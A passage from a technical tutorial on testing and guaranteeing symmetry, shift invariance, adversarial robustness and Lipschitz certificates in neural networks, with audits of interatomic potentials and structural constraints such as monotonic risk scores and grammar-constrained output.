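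A(x) = √( average over g of ‖g⁻¹·f(g·x) − f̄(x)‖² ).

Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* and prove that A is zero only for exact equivariance. If the output should be invariant, no transformation has to be undone, so A is the standard deviation of the outputs over the orbit. For the thermometer model with weights 0.503 and 0.497, A is 0.006 degrees when the readings are 20 and 22, and 3 degrees when they are 1000 and 0.

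For a continuous group, the tester has to sample transformations. Shen and colleagues found that five to ten random rotations per molecule gave a stable estimate. With N samples, the tester should divide the sum of squares by N − 1 instead of N, because the mean f̄ is computed from the same samples.

A model can have a low equivariance error and still be useless. When an unconstrained network failed to learn a difficult target, Domina and colleagues saw its predictions shrink towards zero, and its equivariance error fell with them. Testers should therefore report the prediction error as well.

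### A test procedure

1. Test the whole system, from raw input to final answer, including any resizing or cropping. Check each output separately.
2. Start with transformations that the data format can represent exactly, such as quarter-turns of a square image.
3. Test the network with random weights, before any training. A small error at this stage must come from the architecture, because the network has learned nothing. *GC-LIF* (2026) and *REViT-v2* (2026), which present equivariant networks for images, both include this test.
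4. Repeat the test after training. Some faults are invisible at first. For example, a normalization layer may wrongly have a separate scale for each component of a vector, but these scales usually all start at 1.
5. Repeat it in 64-bit arithmetic. Each 32-bit operation has a relative rounding error of about 10⁻⁷, so a total near 10⁻⁶ is normal and should almost vanish in 64 bits. An error that stays the same has another cause.
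6. Break the symmetry on purpose and confirm that the test notices. *Spin Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (2026) does this for data on a sphere, with a layer that adds 1 to every value in the northern hemisphere. The error rose to about 0.1.
7. Record the largest error and the input that caused it, as well as the average.

Testing only one output can miss a fault that shows up in another. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, built a faulty potential whose energy depends on a fixed direction in the laboratory. They tested it on a cluster of 13 atoms so symmetrical that the direction-dependent part of the energy was the same in every orientation. The energy test found no error beyond rounding, but the forces were clearly wrong.

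The test can also damage its input, because rotating an image by 30 degrees cuts off the corners and requires interpolation between pixels, which blurs the image. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) measures this damage by comparing the original and rotated pixels directly, without a network. The network's error was about three times as large as the damage, but both were tiny and disappeared on a finer grid, so the apparent asymmetry came from the sampling of the image.

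### What 3,000 successful trials show

Suppose a tester repeatedly draws a random input and a random transformation, and counts a failure whenever the output changes by more than a chosen tolerance. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the model's failure rate is just under 0.1%. At that rate, a system that handles a million requests a day would fail almost a thousand times daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials, again without a failure.

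The limit applies only to inputs and transformations drawn in the same way as in the test. If a sensor fails in one reading out of 100,000, there is a 97% chance that 3,000 random trials will include no failed readings. The trials must also be independent, so 3,000 rotations of one molecule provide almost no evidence about how the model handles other molecules.

For a small group, the tester can try every transformation of each input, such as all 24 orders of four options, so only the inputs need sampling. This is impossible for continuous rotations. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026) treats a finite set of test transformations as evidence about those transformations only, not as certification for the whole group. Random sampling is also likely to miss rare failures that an attacker would search for deliberately.

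### Why shifting a photograph by one pixel matters

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, used 1,000 photographs to test whether convolutional networks are invariant to shifts, as researchers had commonly assumed for decades. Moving a photograph by a single pixel changed the network's top answer as often as 30% of the time, depending on the network and on how they moved the photograph. One version of ResNet50 changed its answer for 6% of photographs when they moved the cropping window, and for 20% when they moved a small copy of the photograph on a black background.

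The proof of shift equivariance holds for a convolution evaluated at every pixel, but most networks also shrink their feature maps to save computation, often by keeping only every second position. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) shows the effect on max-pooling by separating it into two steps. Max-pooling first takes the largest value in a small window at every position, which preserves shift equivariance, and then keeps only every second result, which breaks it.

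The table shows how this step changes a row of eight pixels, using windows of two pixels. The row wraps around, so a pixel that moves off the right end reappears at the left end.

| Step | Original row | Row shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| Maximum at every position | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 |
| Keep every second value | 0 1 0 1 (mean 0.5) | 1 1 1 1 (mean 1) |
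| Blur, then keep every second value | 0.5 1 0.5 1 (mean 0.75) | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 (mean 0.75) |
| Keep the stronger half | 1 1 1 1 (mean 1) | 1 1 1 1 (mean 1) |

With ordinary max-pooling, shifting the input by one pixel can double the mean of the pooled output, so even a network that averages over all positions at the end can give a different answer. This is an example of aliasing, which occurs when a signal is sampled less than twice per cycle of its fastest variation. The samples then don't fully capture the signal, and the result depends on where they fall.

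Each step that shrinks the image reduces the number of shifts to which a network is exactly invariant. Azulay and Weiss calculate that the steps in InceptionResNetV2 together shrink the image by a factor of 60 in each direction. The network is therefore exactly invariant only to shifts by multiples of 60 pixels, or one shift in 3,600, so a test must try all the shifts in between.

### Repairing the sampling

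Zhang fixes this by blurring the map before discarding values. In the table, the blur replaces each value with a weighted average of itself (weight 1/2) and its two neighbours (weight 1/4 each), after which the two means agree.

The next nonlinear layer can make the means of the blurred rows differ again. If it subtracts 0.8 and replaces negative numbers with zero, the rows become (0, 0.2, 0, 0.2), with mean 0.1, and (0, 0, 0, 0), with mean 0. Azulay and Weiss therefore consider blurring only a partial solution.

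*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), by Chaman and Dokmanić, introduces an exact fix called adaptive polyphase sampling. The layer compares the values at even positions with those at odd positions and keeps whichever set has the larger norm. Shifting the row by one pixel swaps the two sets, but the layer still picks the same values, as the last row of the table shows. This is a kind of canonicalization, so the output can jump when the two norms are nearly equal. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the fixed rule with a learned one and keeps the guarantee.

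If the output is an image, it should shift by the same amount as the input, but a downsampled map cannot shift by half a position. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) solves this by recording whether the network kept the even or odd positions when it shrank the map, then putting the values back in those positions when it enlarges the map.

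The exact guarantee covers whole-pixel shifts that wrap around the image. When a real camera moves between two photographs, objects shift by fractions of a pixel, and some scenery leaves the frame while new scenery enters. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) notes that anti-aliasing methods, which remove fine detail before sampling, can also handle fractional shifts. No such guarantee covers the change in scenery, because no operation on the second photograph can recover what left the frame.

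Newer architectures such as vision transformers have the same problem. These models cut the image into a fixed grid of patches, and *Alias-Free ViT* describes them as even more sensitive to shifts than convolutional networks. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) proposes averaging a trained model's predictions over several grid positions, without changing the model.

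Averaging the final feature map over all positions also reduces the effect but does not remove it. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), the accuracy of networks with this change still peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling step.

### When the order of addition changes the answer

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the terms can affect the sum. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258.

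Rounding matters for the language models with order-invariant attention because the proof of their invariance ignores it. Cheng and colleagues measured its effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the same 75 questions as in their tests of position encoding and the mask.

| Model | Arithmetic | Same answer in all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16-bit | 49.3% |
| Original | 32-bit | 48.0% |
| Original | 16-bit, fixed order of computation | 46.7% |
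| Order-invariant | 16-bit | 93.3% |
| Order-invariant | 32-bit | 100% |
| Order-invariant | 16-bit, fixed order of computation | 100% |

The original model's sensitivity to input order comes from its structure, so neither higher precision nor a fixed order of computation helped. In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding still caused the order-invariant model to change its answer on five of the 75 questions.

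Fixing the order of computation removes more of the variation than using 32-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities of the options still varied by about one part in a million, which could change the answer to a question with two almost equal options. To fix the order, Cheng and colleagues sorted the options by a code calculated from their text, ran the attention step and then restored the original order, which reduced the measured variation to exactly zero. An engineer who has promised identical answers should therefore fix the order of computation.

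### An audit of 64 interatomic potentials

In October 2026, Hänseroth and Dreßler published tests of 64 pretrained interatomic potentials. The tests need no correct answers for comparison, because they check properties that the true energy must have. To test rotation, they took a 13-atom cluster of each of ten elements, turned it at random eight times and measured the average changes in energy (d_E) and in the forces after turning them back (d_F). The score is

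S = exp(−(d_E / 1 meV + d_F / 1 meV/Å)).

A similar score measures mirror symmetry by comparing the stress in a crystal with the stress in its inverted copy. The table shows some of the results.

| Potential | Rotation score | Mirror score |
|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| NequIP-OAM-L | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| DPA-4-Pro | 0.994 | 0.035 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | 0.919 | 0.148 |
| UMA-S-1p1 | 0.654 | 0.182 |
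| PET-OAM-XL | 0.000 | 0.301 |
| ORB-v2 | 0.000 | 0.019 |

Most architectures with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98. The unconstrained PET, ORB and AllScAIP models scored close to zero.

The scale may exaggerate the practical importance of this contrast. If the two changes add up to 0.1 in the units of the formula, the score is 0.90. A total of 1 gives 0.37, and a total of 5 gives 0.007. Anything much larger rounds to zero, so a model that is off by 10 meV gets the same score as one that is off by 1,000. A model can score zero even if its asymmetry is smaller than the ordinary force errors of good potentials, which were roughly 7 to 18 meV/Å in the earlier accuracy comparison. The score is good for detecting whether a symmetry is exact, but not for judging whether a departure from it would spoil a simulation.

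Rounding also affects the comparison. Of the 64 models, 50 ran in 32-bit arithmetic, which lowers their scores on the most sensitive tests. The 14 that could run in 64-bit arithmetic all came from two families, MACE and DPA, so the audit cannot fully separate the effects of precision and architecture.

DPA-4-Pro has built-in rotational symmetry and passed the rotation test, but it almost completely failed the mirror test. Averaging its predicted stress over the crystal and its inverted copy would restore mirror symmetry exactly, but would double the computation.

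Another test found an apparent bug in the potential M3GNet. Differently shaped repeating cells can describe the same crystal, and the choice of cell should not affect the forces or the energy per atom. M3GNet uses only each atom's surroundings, so it should pass, but it scored 0.29 on a set of tests that included a skewed cell. Tests that used only ordinary cells could have missed the problem. Hänseroth and Dreßler suspect the code that lists each atom's neighbours.

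A model can pass every symmetry test and still be unsafe to use. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned a small MACE model on 572 examples of a molybdenum–sulphur material. Unrestricted training gave a lower force error on new examples than two more cautious ways of fine-tuning, and the model kept its symmetries to within rounding error. When they used this model to simulate a sulphur crystal at 300 K, the simulated temperature rose to nearly 2,000 K within 100 steps, and the simulation broke down at step 140.

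### When a small asymmetry matters

Domina and colleagues compared a PET model's equivariance error with its ordinary error on each test structure. The model output forces and stress directly, and the median ratio was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. These errors add as squares, so even at a ratio of 31%, the equivariance error accounts for only about a tenth of the squared error. Removing it would improve typical accuracy only slightly.

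Recalculating the last layer's weights after training, with a penalty on asymmetry, also reduced the equivariance error and took little computation. For stress, it halved that error and raised the ordinary error by less than 1%. The improvement was modest for the other outputs.

The effect on a simulation is harder to predict from such ratios, because small errors can accumulate over millions of steps. Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024), in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, trained a PET model on 1,593 configurations of liquid water with random rotations. They simulated 512 water molecules for a nanosecond, with and without averaging the model over 36 rotations and reflections. The liquid's structure and the speed at which its molecules moved and turned were the same in both cases, within statistical error. The molecules showed almost no preference for any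 direction.

Ice was a harder test, since its possible arrangements of hydrogen atoms differ in energy by only about 0.3 meV per molecule. The asymmetry changed these differences by about 0.02 meV, too little to matter.

The model's lack of exact rotational symmetry did matter for a single water molecule in a vacuum, which was unlike anything in the training data. With no outside forces, the molecule's angular momentum should stay constant, but the model produced a small false torque that slowly changed its direction. The molecule also slightly preferred some orientations. Averaging over rotations greatly reduced the torque and made the preference too small to detect. A chemist who studies reactions between isolated gas molecules might need this correction, while someone simulating liquid water probably would not.

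Classifiers can be sensitive in a different way, because a small change can switch an answer from one class to another. Domina and colleagues examined a network that labels particle tracks in a neutrino detector. When they rotated the whole event, most labels stayed the same, but a few short pieces of track changed label. These were mostly pieces that were already hard for the network to classify.

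Users of an unconstrained potential can monitor its asymmetry while a simulation runs. Langer and colleagues suggest occasionally computing the rotational average and comparing it with the ordinary prediction. They also used the average as a correction at every tenth step, which takes much less computation than averaging at every step. Both methods can catch problems on inputs the original tests didn't cover.

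## Guarantees against an attacker

Random tests estimate how often a model fails on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can try many versions of an input and use whichever one fools the model. A built-in invariance makes this search useless if the attacker can only apply transformations from the group, because every version gets the same answer. It does not protect against other changes, and an invariance that is too broad gives the attacker a new way to fool the model.

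### Searching for a rotation that fools the model

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues attacked image classifiers with small rotations and shifts. They tried 775 combinations on each image, rotating it by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to about a tenth of its size. In the "worst version" columns below, an image counts as correct only if the classifier got every combination right. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes.

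| Training | CIFAR-10, random version | CIFAR-10, worst version | ImageNet, random version | ImageNet, worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.9% | 2.8% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.9% | 58.9% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 92.4% | 69.2% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained with augmentation was as accurate on randomly transformed images as on the originals, but the search found a version that it misclassified for about a third of the images. Testing only on random transformations would therefore have wrongly suggested that the network had learned the invariance. "Worst of ten" training draws ten random transformations of each example and trains on the one with the highest loss, which takes about six times as long. Combining this training with a majority vote over several random transformations of each input raised accuracy on the worst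 version of each image to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

The attacker does not need to see the network's weights. Ten random tries per image reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20%. A search that followed the gradient of the loss, the usual method for attacks on individual pixels, only reduced it to 63% because the search got stuck at local peaks. A tester who relied on the gradient search would have badly overestimated the network's resistance.

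Newer and much larger models still have this problem. *Lost in Translation* (2024) measured how often a model's result holds under every shift an attacker may choose. DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model, scored below 63% for single-pixel shifts. A network exactly invariant to wrap-around shifts was also far from robust, because realistic shifts bring new pixels into the frame.

The guarantee is more useful for molecules and other sets of points than for photographs, because a program can rotate points by any angle without losing information. A network with quarter-turn symmetry has no guarantee against a 30-degree rotation of a photograph. However, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites evidence that rotation-equivariant networks are significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks.

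### When the answer should have changed

An attacker can also alter an input so that the correct answer changes but the model's output doesn't. The simplest case is a wrongly chosen symmetry. If a digit classifier is invariant to all rotations, an attacker can turn a 6 into a 9 without changing the output. Ordinary networks have many unintended invariances that allow this kind of attack.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with a network that they could run backwards. Its output contained the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and many other numbers that the classifier ignored. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another, and ran the network backwards to get a new image. It looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities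 as the first. A gradient-based search produced nearly the same effect in a standard network, ResNet152.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the usual training loss. Once a network can predict the label from a few features, using the others reduces the loss only slightly.

Training a network to resist small changes can make excessive invariance worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of the test digits, its answer was correct and provably would not change if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then altered digits within that limit to look like other digits, and asked 40 people to label the results. The classifier's answers matched the human labels for 63% of the 100 images altered by a program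 and 12% of the 50 altered by hand by a researcher.

The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the wrong property. If the guaranteed distance is larger than the smallest change that turns a 3 into a 5, the classifier must classify that 5 as a 3. If the distance is smaller, the guarantee excludes larger harmless changes, such as a slight shift of the whole digit. No single distance avoids both problems, because the size of a pixel change does not determine whether it changes the image's meaning.

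Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance measure that always matches human labels is as hard as the classification task, because a program with such a measure could label every image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example. In their experiments, training on rotated and shifted digits made models agree with people more often, but models trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse on the altered digits than an undefended network.

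### Does invariance make small attacks easier?

Even a correct invariance can make a network easier to attack. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge et al., 2021) gives a simple example with two images of d pixels each. One has a white dot (value 1) on a grey background (value 0), and the other has a black dot (value −1) in the same place.

A linear classifier can look at the dot's pixel alone. To reach the boundary between the classes, an attacker has to change that pixel by 1. If the classifier must also ignore shifts that wrap around, all its weights have to be equal, so it can use only the sum of the pixels. The attacker can then subtract 1/d from every pixel of the white-dot image, which brings the sum to zero. The length of this change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, is

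√(d·(1/d)²) = 1/√d.

For an image of 28 × 28 pixels this is 1/28, or about 0.036, and no single pixel changes by more than 0.0013.

Singla and colleagues prove that a very wide two-layer convolutional network learns the same boundary in this example. They also trained networks on handwritten digits with different amounts of wrap-around padding. As the padding grew, the share of random shifts that left the answer unchanged rose from 18% to 98%, and the networks became easier to fool with small pixel changes. On ImageNet, AlexNet was less consistent under shifts than newer convolutional networks and harder to fool, but these networks differ in many other ways. Singla and colleagues also cite experiments by Kamath and colleagues in which more rotation invariance, learned or built in, made networks less robust.

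The effect depends on the data. In another experiment, where the classes consisted of waves of different frequencies, the shift-invariant network was more robust. The average change needed to fool it was 0.272, compared with 0.129 for a network without the invariance. When random patterns replaced the waves, the shift-invariant network was less robust, at 0.033 compared with 0.113. Shifting a wave gives a mixture of the same two basic waves, while shifting a random pattern produces many new directions that the classifier has to handle.

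The loss is avoidable even for the two dots. The function max(x) + min(x), which adds the brightest and darkest pixels, is also invariant to shifts, and it gives 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. The smallest change an attacker can make to bring the first value to zero is to darken the white pixel and one other pixel by 0.5 each. This change has length 0.71 however large the image is. The trade-off therefore depends on which invariant function the network learns. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) investigates whether equivariant layers can improve robustness without any special training.

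Defending against both kinds of attack at once is harder than defending against either alone. Engstrom and colleagues found that training against pixel changes did not protect networks from rotations, and that the damage from the two attacks was roughly additive. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) proves that, in a simple statistical model, no linear classifier does better than a trivial one against the combination.

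### Limiting how fast the output can change

A separate guarantee can cover small changes of every kind. The thermometer model w·(a + b) ignores the order of its readings for any w, but an error of one degree in one reading changes the output by |w| degrees. Limiting that sensitivity means limiting w. For a whole network, the corresponding limit is a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

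Suppose F(x) is a classifier's list of scores, y is the class with the highest score, and j is any other class. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the scores change by some vector u whose length is at most L·‖δ‖. The lead of y over j then shrinks by u_j − u_y. For a given length of u, this is largest when one score rises and the other falls by the same amount, so

u_j − u_y ≤ √2·‖u‖ ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖.

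The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. No change shorter than

margin / (√2·L)

can alter the answer. This distance is the certified radius. With scores of 2.1 and 1.4 and L = 1, the margin is 0.7 and the radius is 0.7/1.414, or about 0.49. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, point out that the certificate takes only one run of the network. They also stress that it proves the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

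Every network made of standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, but computing the smallest one is NP-hard, and simple estimates are usually far too large to be useful. A large margin alone does not protect a network from small changes to its input. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network classified a photograph with a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 reduced the margin to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same photograph.

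### Keeping each layer within the limit

If one layer stretches differences by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. Designers therefore usually limit every layer to a factor of 1, so that the whole network has L = 1. ReLU already satisfies this limit. A linear layer satisfies it if the largest singular value of its weight matrix W, the most that W can stretch any vector, is at most 1. Orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths, are a common choice. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them:

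- **Add a penalty to the loss.** The term ‖WᵀW − I‖² is zero only when W is orthogonal. Training brings W close to this but rarely all the way, so the limit holds only approximately.
- **Compute W from free parameters.** For any square matrix θ, the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal. In the 2 × 2 case it is a rotation, and training can only choose the angle. The limit holds for all values of θ, just as a built-in invariance holds for all weights.
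- **Change the training step.** The program starts with an orthogonal W and multiplies it by a small rotation at each step, so that W stays orthogonal.

The network also has to learn margins that are large relative to L. Dividing all the scores by ten would divide both L and the margin by ten, so the radius would not change. Designers therefore use a loss that penalizes any example whose margin is below √2·L·ε, where ε is the radius they want.

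Programming errors can invalidate the certificates. A common method for estimating the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early gives a value of L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues report that a formal check of one well-known program found flaws that let it certify 98.42% of a set of test digits at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks within that distance succeeded.

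Standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant because they multiply the input by itself, which makes them more sensitive as the input grows. Researchers have designed modified versions, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Brau and colleagues also describe a method for text that certifies a classifier against a certain number of edits. A guarantee against a few edits would not cover prompt injection, in which an attacker adds whole sentences of instructions.

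### How much accuracy can be certified

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The best results on photographs come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which trained networks with up to two billion weights by keeping their matrices orthogonal at each step. The table compares these networks with BRONet, a leading design from 2025.

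| Model | Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at a larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% at 108/255 |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% at 108/255 |
| BRONet | ImageNet | 52.3% | 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | 22.4% at 1 |

The last figure is from a separate LipNeXt model trained for the larger radius. Its accuracy without an attack was 41.0%. All the results except LipNeXt's on ImageNet came from models that were also trained on artificially generated images. Without those images, LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.2% at the smallest radius.

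These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, each usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A radius of 36/255 allows a change of about two-thirds of a step in every value, which nobody would notice, or of 36 steps in a single value. Excessive invariance is therefore probably a smaller problem here than for the digits, where the guaranteed distance was much larger.

A network can also learn to resist attacks through adversarial training. At each step, a program searches for a small change to the input that increases the loss, and the network trains on the altered example. The search can miss the worst change, so unlike a certificate, this method gives no guarantee. According to Brau and colleagues, the best such network on CIFAR-10 has 74% accuracy under attack, after training on 300 million generated images. This figure cannot be ranked against the certified ones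 because they do not all use the same measure of the size of a change.

*LiST* (2026) explains that certified accuracy is a lower limit on a model's true accuracy under the worst allowed change, while accuracy against known attacks is an upper limit. A better attack can therefore lower the 74%, but not a correctly computed certified accuracy.

More data helps both methods, with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. For adversarial training, they cite an estimate that reaching a plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the current best network.

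Randomized smoothing can certify a model without changing its layers. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common answers have probabilities p_A and p_B, the certified radius is

(σ/2)·(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The program can only estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading methods for changes measured by length.

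### One certificate for a whole orbit

Invariance and bounded sensitivity are more useful together. Suppose a classifier f is invariant and has a certified radius ε at the input x. An attacker changes x slightly to x′, within that radius, and then applies any transformation g from the group. The answer is

f(g·x′) = f(x′) = f(x).

The first step uses the invariance and the second uses the certificate, so a certificate computed at one input covers every transformed version of that input and of the region around it.

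For example, suppose a classifier ignores the order of its inputs and has a certified radius of 0.49 at (1, 2, 6). An attacker submits (6.2, 1.1, 2.1), which is about 6.6 from the original, far outside the radius. But reordering it gives (1.1, 2.1, 6.2), which is only 0.24 away, so the guarantee applies. The proof covers every reordering, so nobody has to find the right one.

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, extend this to outputs that should transform with the input. As in a test of equivariance error, they undo the transformation on the output before comparing, and they require that

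the distance between f(x) and g⁻¹·f(g·x′) is at most δ

for every g and every x′ within ε of x. When ε = 0, this is a limit on the equivariance error. If the model is exactly equivariant, g⁻¹·f(g·x′) equals f(x′), so an ordinary certificate that ignores the group is enough. The argument assumes that the task really has the symmetry.

An engineer can obtain both guarantees by averaging a Lipschitz network F over a small group. Quarter-turns only move pixels, so they do not change the distance between two images. The average F̄ therefore satisfies

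‖F̄(x) − F̄(x′)‖ ≤ average over g of ‖F(g·x) − F(g·x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

It has the same limit L as the original network and is exactly invariant. Canonicalization can destroy the limit if it has jumps.

Smoothing preserves a symmetry only if the noise and the method of combining the outputs both respect it. Normally distributed noise of equal strength in every direction has the same distribution after a rotation. A majority vote works for labels, but taking the median of each component of a force vector would break rotational symmetry. Schuchardt and colleagues instead use the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the predicted outputs.

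They applied this to DimeNet++, a network that predicts the forces on atoms. The certificate covers every rotation of the molecule, but only very small changes in its shape. When the atoms moved by up to 2 femtometres in total, the certified limit on the change in the predicted forces was, on average, 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's ordinary error. That distance is 0.00002 Å, about 1/5,000 of the 0.1 Å that Bigi and colleagues took as a noticeable movement of an atom.

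## Safety properties that structure can enforce

Besides symmetry and limits on how fast the output can change, designers can guarantee that the output does not depend on a chosen input, that a score only rises or only falls as a given input increases, that outputs stay within a permitted set, that a controlled system stays within a safe region, and that untrusted text cannot choose an agent's actions. Some of these guarantees come from the network's layers and others from ordinary code around the network.

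### Withholding an input

Suppose a lender wants its credit model to ignore an applicant's religion. If s is the religion and x is the rest of the application, the property is

f(x, s) = f(x, s′) for all x, s and s′.

The lender can guarantee this by leaving s out, so that the network computes its answer from x alone.

The guarantee covers only changes to the religion on the form when everything else stays the same. It does not make approvals statistically independent of religion, because other inputs may be correlated with it. Suppose equal numbers of people apply from two districts. In the north, 90% of applicants belong to religion A and 10% to religion B, and in the south the proportions are reversed. A model whose only input is the district approves 70% of northern applicants and 40% of southern ones. It therefore approves 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67% of applicants from religion A and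 43% of those from religion B.

Leaving out the district as well may not help, since surnames or shopping habits can carry the same information. Equal approval rates also depend on who applies, so the same network could have equal rates in one city and unequal rates in another. The network's architecture therefore cannot guarantee equal rates unless the network ignores its inputs.

### Scores that never fall when a symptom worsens

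A hospital might require that a patient's risk score never goes down when a symptom gets worse:

if s ≤ s′, then f(s, x) ≤ f(s′, x) for every x.

This property is called monotonicity, and a model can learn the opposite from its training data. In a well-known case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, models trained on hospital records learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals had been sending asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate.

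To build in monotonicity, a designer uses only non-decreasing functions such as ReLU between layers and allows no negative weights on any path from s to the output. The program can store a free number v and use e^v as the weight, so training cannot make it negative. For example, let s be breathlessness on a scale from 0 to 4 and a the patient's age in decades:

score = 3·ReLU(2s + a − 8) + 0.5·ReLU(s − a + 6).

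For a 50-year-old, the score is 1 at s = 1, 4.5 at s = 2 and 11 at s = 3. The negative weight on age in the second term is allowed because the hospital required nothing about age.

With ReLU and non-negative weights, the score can get steeper as s grows but can never level off. Functions that flatten out, such as the sigmoid, remove this restriction. Another option is a lattice network, which stores a score at each corner of a grid and interpolates between them. For two inputs s and t between 0 and 1, with scores θ₀₀, θ₁₀, θ₀₁ and θ₁₁ at the corners, the slope in s is

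(1 − t)·(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + t·(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁).

If both differences are non-negative, the slope is non-negative everywhere in the square, so training only has to maintain two inequalities. A grid for n inputs has at least 2ⁿ corners, so designers combine many small lattices that each use a few inputs.

The requirement has to be medically correct. It would be wrong for body temperature, since very low and very high values are both dangerous. The guarantee also holds only if the other inputs stay fixed. If a patient becomes more breathless and a nurse gives oxygen, the blood oxygen reading may improve and the total score may fall.

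Some designs combine an exact guarantee with an approximate one. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (Nye, 2025) describes networks built from smooth versions of logical operations. Its version of AND is σ(β·(x + y − 1.5)), where σ is the sigmoid function and β controls its steepness. This function is monotonic for every positive β, but it matches AND exactly only in the limit as β grows. With β = 10, two true inputs give 0.993 instead of 1.

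### Confining the output to a permitted set

A designer can also define a set C(x) of permitted outputs for each input x and require the network's output f(x) to lie in C(x) for every setting of the weights.

For text, the usual method is grammar-constrained generation. Before the model picks each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text and sets the probability of all others to zero. If a field must contain "low", "medium" or "high", the model cannot write "unknown". Every finished text is valid, but a length limit can stop the model before it finishes.

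The content can still be wrong, and the constraint can even change which valid answer the model is most likely to give. Suppose an unconstrained model starts its answer with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and goes on to write a valid text in 1% of cases after A and always after B. About 92% of its valid texts would then start with B. The constrained program checks only whether a valid continuation exists, so it still starts with A 90% of the time.

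For numerical outputs, a final layer can move a forbidden answer to the nearest permitted one. HardNet, which Youngjae Min and Navid Azizan introduced in 2024, does this for linear limits. For a single limit a·y ≤ b, the layer replaces the network's output y with

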